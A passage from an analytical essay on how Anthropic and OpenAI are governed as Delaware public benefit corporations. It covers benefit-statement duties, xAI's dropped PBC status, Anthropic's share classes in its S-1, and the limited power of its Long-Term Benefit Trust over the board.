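OpenAI Group is still private, and at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, but neither is likely to sue. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would in effect have to sue themselves. Microsoft is a commercial partner with its own interest in OpenAI's products. If OpenAI lists its shares, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

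### Missing statements and the right to inspect records

The ownership threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty in section 365(a). The duty to give stockholders a benefit statement is in section 366, so on a plain reading, someone with a single share could sue if the company failed to provide the statement. The statute doesn't set a fine or provide a special procedure, so the stockholder would have to ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the company to produce it.

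Such a case might be fairly simple, because a company has either issued a statement or it hasn't. But the company could end it by sending out a short set of slides covering the four required points. Suing over a weak statement would be harder, because the company could argue that a complaint about the board's choice of objectives is really about how it balances competing interests, in which case the threshold would apply after all.

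Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets stockholders inspect certain company documents for a proper purpose, however few shares they own. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to a fixed list of documents. The list still includes board minutes, the papers directors received for their meetings, and anything the company sent to stockholders generally in the past three years.

Past benefit statements would fall into the last category. Minutes and board papers could be more revealing, because they might show when the directors adopted their objectives, whether they discussed any others, and whether they considered the public benefit before a major release. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must first offer some evidence of it, and a missing benefit statement would help meet that requirement.

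The right to inspect is of limited use to the wider public because a company can demand confidentiality in return for its records. Private companies also often ask employees and investors to waive the right. At a listed company, however, anyone who buys one share is entitled to the next benefit statement. A statement sent to all of Anthropic's stockholders will therefore be almost as public as one on its website, even though the law does not require publication.

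### How many companies report

The best early evidence on compliance comes from states with stricter rules than Delaware's. In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of these 123 corporations, 23 had closed, merged or become inactive, and only eight of the remaining 100 had a report.

Murray searched every page of the websites of the 76 companies that had one and tried to contact the other 24. Two of those replied, and both admitted they had not written a report. Leaving out the 22 that did not reply would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%. Murray made all the inquiries within a week so that companies would not hear about the study and quickly produce a report. He had expected 30% to 60% to comply.

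Most of these companies were small, and some may not have known about the rule. One representative told Murray that the company had no report because it was still in a pilot phase without revenue, although the law has no such exception. Larger companies did better, and the clothing maker Patagonia and Greyston Bakery, for example, both produced reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of lawyers and are unlikely to overlook the duty, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of whether they will comply.

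The study is more relevant to enforcement. None of the four states had a specific penalty for a missing report, and customers could not sue even if a company admitted it had no report. Murray also doubted that stockholders would do much to protect other people's interests when these conflicted with their own. Delaware's rule has the same weaknesses, and researchers cannot repeat the study there by checking websites because companies can keep their statements private.

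The B Lab representative argued that the market would punish companies with poor reports. Murray replied that if public pressure were enough, there would be little need for a benefit corporation law. He also cites the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who doubt the value of compulsory disclosure in general. They argue that many disclosures are too complex for their readers and that lawmakers use them as a substitute for better regulation. Their objection has some force for a benefit report on advanced AI, since few stockholders could judge whether a safety test was adequate. But journalists and researchers could judge this if the company published enough detail.

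The empirical study *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* also finds a gap between theory and practice. It concludes that the law's default rules, which apply unless a company's charter changes them, have significant limitations that undermine companies' commitment to their public benefit. A company that wants a stronger commitment has to write one into its own documents.

### xAI's change of status

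Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", The Decoder reported. According to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company ended this status in May 2024, when Musk was already in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

The change received no attention at the time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups behind Not For Private Gain, later found the filings, and CNBC reported on them in 2025. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report, xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. In May 2025, a lawyer for Musk still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI. Legal Advocates accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then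 abandoning it.

xAI may not have missed many reports. The model law gives a company 120 days after the end of its financial year, so a report for 2023 would have been due around the end of April 2024 if Nevada's timetable is the same and xAI's year ended in December. xAI gave up its status the following month.

Under the model law, a company must assess itself against an outside organisation's standard, but no outsider has to make or check the assessment. The Decoder therefore probably overstated Nevada's rule when it also wrote that the law required an outsider to assess xAI every year.

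A Delaware PBC can also give up its PBC status by amending its charter. The board must propose the amendment and the stockholders must approve it. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020, but a majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and OpenAI Group needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to change its mission. These arrangements make a quiet exit like xAI's less likely, but they come from the companies' own structures, not from PBC law.

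### Anthropic's report and its public benefit fund

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it should have given its stockholders at least two benefit statements by the end of 2025. None appears to be public. Anthropic has since released its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promises in the foreword to publish a new one every year. Delaware requires a statement only every two years and doesn't require companies to publish it. Anthropic could drop its promise of annual reports more easily than a charter requirement.

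The report may or may not be the statement section 366 requires. On its page introducing the report, Anthropic explains that a PBC must balance the interests of shareholders and the public, but it doesn't mention the duty to report to stockholders. If the report is meant to be that statement, it should contain all four required parts.

Anthropic organises its assessment around five "pillars", each of which describes a state of the world:

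- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

These could serve as the board's objectives, but they make it difficult to judge Anthropic's own performance. For example, the third pillar includes democracies holding the lead in AI, and if they do, Anthropic might have contributed a great deal or very little. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company directly controls only some of the outcomes. Whether democracies should aim to lead in AI is also a political question, and a Chinese user of AI might not see their lead as a benefit to humanity.

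The foreword gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a job that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a health team used Claude to build dashboards that revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

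Such examples do not by themselves satisfy the law's third requirement, which calls for facts based on standards the board has adopted. To judge whether finding 33,000 flaws is a success, a reader would need to know how many Anthropic had hoped to find, how many were later fixed, and how many attackers found with similar models. The assessment gives each pillar two or three pages, which leaves little room for such detail. It ends with two pages of comments from the company's trust, which does not answer to management.

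Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes another part of the company's public benefit work. On 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At a valuation of $965 billion, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

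The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, and that it will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations. A charity with $48 billion would have to file a Form 990 naming its domestic grant recipients, and an attorney general could act if its directors misused the money. Neither safeguard generally applies to a company's own subsidiary, so the public will have to rely on what Anthropic chooses to report and what securities law requires it to disclose.

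Anthropic also says that most of its public benefit work takes place inside the business, including safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. It acknowledges that this work has commercial value. A safer model is easier to sell, and a discount can win a long-term customer. That doesn't make the work less beneficial, but a reader of a benefit report would need to know what Anthropic did for the public that it would not have done for profit.

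### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells investors about its balancing duty on the cover of its registration statement for the share sale. It calls its governance "novel" and says it created its trust to help it strike this balance responsibly. Willison (2026) found that the company's stated purpose has changed once. Its 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions use an even less specific phrase, "long-term benefit".

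The document likely says more about dangers than a benefit report would. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and a warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. Investors can sue if a company leaves an important risk out of such a document, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include bad news. A company has less to fear from leaving bad news out of a benefit report.

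In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. There is a reasonable case for that position, since rivals might overtake a company that slowed down alone, but it also means investors should not expect the mission to cost them much.

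### The case for the PBC form

Supporters of the PBC form can reply that its main purpose is to protect directors, not to help outsiders sue them. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, made this point with his example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. The provisions that make it hard to punish directors who neglect the mission also protect directors who put it first. If Anthropic's board turned down a very profitable contract because it considered the work dangerous, investors would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. Directors of an ordinary company who openly put the public's interest above the stockholders' would take a greater legal risk.

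This protection is probably worth more to an AI developer than to most companies, because delaying a model can cost billions of dollars. It also gives the board more power at investors' expense, which is why they generally dislike the form, as Ortutay reports. But stockholders of Veeva Systems, a software company, approved its change to a PBC in 2021, just over seven years after it went public.

The protection helps the public only if directors want to use it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not know how to measure it. A benefit statement is unlikely to correct this, because the same people choose the objectives and assess the results.

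Kreps gives the example of competition from Chinese models that may answer almost any question, however dangerous. American companies could respond by loosening their own safeguards. If Anthropic's board did so after an informed discussion, it could argue that keeping customers away from less careful rivals benefited humanity. It would then have two years to explain the decision to stockholders, using measures it chose.

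## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide what the public benefit requires, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses most of the directors. Its purpose is to see that the company pursues its mission as well as profit. The agreement governing the trust was private for three years, until Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026.

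### How the trust got its board seats

The trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock, which does not expire. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one.

Anthropic created Class T in 2023, as it closed a round of private investment, and handed the trust its board seats in stages. In its announcement that year, Anthropic tied the stages to elapsed time and money raised, and promised the trust a majority within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion that the trust reached its majority on 14 April 2026, before the September 2027 deadline.

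The majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the LessWrong user loops described the board.

| Director in early October 2026 | Background | Who filled the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Common stockholders |
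| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | The trust, by process of elimination |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

With three directors on each side, a vote could end in a tie, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break it unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all three agreed. The trustees could have moved to fill the seat at any point during those months.

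Under the S-1, the trust cannot select a majority of the board on its own, because its choice for the fourth seat needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

The trust has little authority beyond board seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders. Loops also found that Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in majority ownership.

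Notice gives the trustees time to react but no right to refuse. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. For most business decisions, including the release of a model, that seems true only if the trust's directors vote as the trustees want. The clearest veto in the September certificate protected the trust itself by barring anyone from converting its share into ordinary stock without its consent.

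### The trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, it said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service.

By late October four of the five seats had occupants, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Besides Bernanke, they were:

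- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Five days before the S-1, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined only that month.

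Turnover has been high. Nine people have held the five seats since 2023, and Shah is the only original trustee left. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left within the first year, as did Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who both run nonprofits, finished their terms in January 2026. That month, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He was still a trustee in June but was not among the four in October.

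One-year terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job. They also mean that a trustee who annoys the others, or whom the company wants gone, needs the other trustees' votes again within a year. How much this matters depends on what consultation with the company involves. If Anthropic only comments on a list of names, the trustees can ignore it. If they would never appoint someone the company disliked, trustees will increasingly be people who get on well with the management they are meant to check.

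In the S-1, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October group covers the last three well, but none of its four members made their career in AI safety. The trust appears to have had no AI safety specialist since Christiano left in 2024. Stubbs could follow a technical argument about a dangerous model, and the trustees can presumably ask experts for advice, but they would probably rely heavily on Anthropic's own staff to interpret test results.

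The ban on holding equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it applies only to the trustees themselves, and several of them have run nonprofits that depend on donations. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and its new Public Benefit Fund may also make large grants. A trustee who owns no shares could still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with some of the world's richest donors. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a decision, and a rule against grants to trustees' employers would deal with the conflict.

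### What outsiders knew before the S-1

Until September 2026, the main sources on the trust were Anthropic's announcements, the article by Morley and his fellow lawyers, and the company's certificates of incorporation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the certificates from Delaware and shared them online, as Willison found.

The certificates set out the powers of the Class T share, but the rules binding the people who held it were in the private trust agreement. Such agreements don't have to be private. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, through a trust whose agreement is public. When the parties amended that agreement, the Oversight Board (2023) published a list of the amendments and a clean copy of the new text.

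The main uncertainty was how easily stockholders could change or abolish Anthropic's trust. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to amend it:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree on a change. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of the stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

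They called the third route "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the percentages.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, argued that stockholders could remove the trust as soon as it became inconvenient if the required supermajority was low or a few friendly investors held most of the votes. Trustees who knew this might never use their power. The post also noted the lawyers' statement that the company and certain long-term stockholders could enforce the trust, though its author did not know what this meant. It argued that Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing one document, and that its failure to do so was some evidence that the document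 would disappoint people.

The same month, Anthropic told TIME magazine that Amazon and Google, its largest corporate investors, owned no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards a supermajority. This mattered because those two companies had the most obvious commercial reason to want the trust gone. But it left open who did hold the votes. Researchers later found some voting thresholds in the certificates but still could not tell how much stock each investor or founder owned.

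The certificate that Anthropic filed in September 2026 made the question harder to answer from public records. Loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement. The certificate also referred to a private "Voting Agreement" to which the trust seemed to be a party. Loops suspected that this agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in a certain way. The suspicion was reasonable, because three weeks later the S-1 described a committee's right to approve the fourth director. An earlier certificate had required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director to approve certain decisions, but the list of those decisions was also in a private agreement.

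### What the S-1 added

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June 2026, almost five months before the public saw one. The founders' plans first became public in September, when The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for Dario Amodei and the six other founders. Palantir, a data analysis company, gives its three founders a similar block of votes.

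Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the S-1's 33 exhibits one by one. The trust agreement is Exhibit 99.1, an agreement among the founders is Exhibit 99.2, and the charter and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price of computer chips. The exhibits include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing titled "Voting Agreement", possibly because start-ups' voting agreements usually end when the company lists its shares.

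The S-1 divides the votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
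| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The terms of Class N stock confirm what Anthropic told TIME, that Amazon and Google hold no voting shares. But if either company sells its stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes.

The single Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their ownership stake would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their stock as they have pledged, their stake will fall to about 2%, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the vote. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce that percentage either. Anthropic warns public investors in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the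 outcome" of a vote.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may keep at least some of the ordinary votes attached to any shares he gives to charity. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, which are permanent authorisations to vote someone else's stock, that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

A majority of the founders who remain in their company must agree on how to vote its special Class F share. If they can't, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the other stockholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. While three remain, two of them make a majority, so two people could in principle direct half of the vote at Anthropic.

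The founders' control also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, but it makes an exception for a "controlled company", and Anthropic states in the S-1 that it is one.

The exhibits matter more for changes to the trust than the certificate researchers had relied on, because the trust agreement sets the rules for amending the trust. The founders' share also affects how hard it is to reach a supermajority. Suppose the rule required 75% of all votes and counted the founders' share in full. Outside investors could not reach 75% without the founders, while the founders would need only half of everyone else's votes. If the threshold were 85%, the founders would need about 70% of those votes. Under such a rule, the founders' share would protect the trust from investors acting alone but leave it more exposed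 to the founders.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They would probably do so through the Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described this stock a month earlier as carrying a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. An employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the stock, so a safety researcher who left in protest and joined another AI company would also lose a vote on the trust's future.

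### A dispute over releasing a model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model, the founders want to release it within days, and the trustees have read test results that convince them it is too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release. They would have to work through the board:

1. They advise the founders to wait. The advice doesn't bind anyone.
2. They ask the directors they elected to call a vote. Those directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement, so the trustees can persuade but not instruct them.
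3. The board votes. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors can order a delay if they stay together. With a seat empty, the vote may be tied, and under the rules in force in early October Dario Amodei would break the tie. Wanting to release a product would probably not count as a conflict of interest.
4. If a director whom the trust elected votes with the founders, the trustees can remove that person and elect someone else. For one of the four seats they need the committee's consent.
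5. The new majority orders the delay. If the chief executive refuses to obey, it can dismiss him.

The first three steps might take a few days. The fourth could take weeks, because the trustees would need to find someone willing to join a listed company's board during a public fight. The trustees also need to hear about the test results in time, but the known notice requirements cover transfers of models and of control, and an ordinary product launch may not trigger them.

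The founders would have the advantage of running the company. Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so they would usually know about a problem first and could release the model before the directors met. They could withhold the committee's consent to a new fourth director while they controlled the committee. Their Class F share lets them choose the directors the trust does not choose, but it does not let them remove the trust's directors.

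If the board still ordered a delay, the founders could try to change the trust's powers with the employees' support, but that would also take time. A listed company normally has to send stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before acting on a decision that some of them approved in writing, and a full stockholders' meeting usually takes longer to arrange. A determined trust with four loyal directors could therefore probably hold back a model for several weeks, though the founders could probably win after that if most employees agreed with them.

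OpenAI's experience suggests that the employees might decide the matter sooner, with or without a formal vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and that he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. They gave way because the staff might otherwise have quit en masse, although nobody had legally overruled the board.

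Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat. The company's employees own stock whose value may depend on the next model, which gives them a reason to side with the founders. But many joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and they might support a delay if they saw the same test results as the trustees. The trustees would need to explain their decision to the staff quickly and in detail, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

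### Who can sue trustees who do nothing

The trustees might be more likely to do too little than to rebel. They could leave a board seat empty and reappoint directors without asking how they had voted, while still being paid.

Anthropic is one of the private parties that can enforce the trust, but it is unlikely to sue the trustees for being too passive. A company's board normally decides whether it sues, and the trustees chose several of Anthropic's directors. Management would have even less reason to object to trustees who left it alone.

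Among stockholders, only those who have held large stakes for a long time can sue, so most people who bought shares in November 2026 will have to wait. The founders have held stock since 2021 and together own about 10%, so they and the early investors are the most likely to qualify. An active trust might obstruct their plans, so they would be more likely to sue the trustees for doing too much than too little.

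Even someone willing to sue the trustees might not win. Courts generally let trustees use their discretion unless they act in bad faith or ignore their task altogether. Delaware also lets a trust agreement protect trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct. A judge might order the trustees to fill a seat that had been empty for a year, but would be very reluctant to decide whom they should appoint or how hard that person should question management.

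Members of the public cannot easily gain the power to enforce the trust. A Delaware court appoints an enforcer only if a purpose trust has none. Since Anthropic's agreement provides for enforcers, a judge would have little reason to appoint an outsider, such as a safety campaigner.

It is also doubtful that any attorney general supervises the trust, because Delaware's law on purpose trusts covers noncharitable ones. An attorney general could argue that "the long-term benefit of humanity" is a charitable purpose, since the mission of OpenAI's charity is nearly the same. But a charity must serve only the public, while Anthropic's trustees must help a business combine its mission with the pursuit of profit. A court would probably accept that the drafters deliberately created something other than a charity.

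Delaware's attorney general can ask a court there to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its legal powers. That would threaten Anthropic's existence and be out of proportion to the failings of a passive trust. California's supervision of charities does not help either, for the same reason that Delaware's does not. Both states could still use consumer protection law against Anthropic if it misled people about the trust.

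Anthropic's trustees therefore have much less outside supervision than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. But they are more separate from the business, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

### The critics and the case for the design

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through their special share, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support that view. A former central banker and a think-tank president can judge whether a board is asking sensible questions, but they may not notice when it misses a crucial technical one.

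Judging from how it introduces new trustees, Anthropic would reply that powerful AI raises more than technical problems. When Bernanke joined, the company wrote that he would contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. That work is useful, but an economist could do it as an ordinary adviser. A seat on the trust is valuable because it comes with power over the board, which the trustees would need most in a dispute about safety.

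Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in Harvard Business Review in 2023 that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive. In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed the S-1 and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The trust deals with only part of that problem. The trustees have no shares, but employees do, and Anthropic depends on suppliers that are also investors. Rijo notes that some of Google's promised funding depends on Anthropic's revenue. Whatever the trustees thought, a board that delayed a major model could lose money it was counting on to build the next one.

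Founder control is not unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At most such companies, the founders choose the board directly. Anthropic's founders could have kept the power to choose most of the directors, but they gave it to the trust, which is hard for investors to challenge as long as the founders support it. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could buy every Class A share on the market and still not get a majority of the votes.

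The failsafe also protects the company in case the trustees, who have no money at stake and no voters to answer to, are mistaken or pursue a personal cause at its expense. Morley and colleagues called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and it is sensible to keep a way out of an experiment. But the failsafe can also be used when the trustees are right. Requiring the employees' agreement partly addresses this problem, because they know the technology and the founders couldn't easily bully so many people. It would be a better safeguard if the employees didn't have so much of their wealth in Anthropic stock.

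The trust may well matter most in later decades. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* presents it as a plan for long after Anthropic's leaders leave. When the Class F share lapses, the trust will still elect most of the board, and ordinary stockholders will elect the rest. Founders who distrust their successors, or the stock market, have good reason to set up a trust like this early. But Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful soon, and the founders could easily still be in charge when the most dangerous models arrive.

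### Liability for the S-1, and what stays private

Anthropic took a fairly small legal risk when it described the trust in its 2023 announcement. An investor who relied on a false statement could have sued for fraud, but would normally have had to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A member of the public who admired the trust and subscribed to Claude would have had an even weaker case.

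The S-1 is different because of section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains an important false statement, or is misleading because it leaves something out, people who bought the shares can sue without proving intent. The company has almost no defence except that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. The directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. A deliberate falsehood is a crime. Congress gave companies some protection for honest predictions that turn out wrong, but not for those made in a first sale of shares to the public.

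This gives many people a reason to check what Anthropic writes about the trust. If the company had described the trustees as independent while a secret agreement told them how to vote, its directors and bankers could have been liable for the omission. That liability probably explains why the exhibits contained information that researchers had requested for three years without success.

Section 11, however, protects investors. A plaintiff must have bought shares and lost money, and can recover at most the drop from the offer price of $83. If Anthropic had exaggerated the trust's power and the share price rose anyway, nobody would have a claim under section 11, even if the public had been badly misled. Claims expire no later than three years after the offering. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

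A stock market listing also requires Anthropic to report changes to its charter promptly, describe its directors to stockholders every year, and tell the public within four business days when a director leaves or joins. A vacancy like the one Kreps left will therefore be easier to notice.

These duties fall on the company, not the trust. The trustees don't have to publish minutes, explain why they chose a director, report on their work each year, or disclose what advice they gave Anthropic's leaders and whether the leaders took it. The trust's commentary in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report was voluntary. The four-day rule doesn't cover trustees either, so one could resign over a model without Anthropic having to report the reason.
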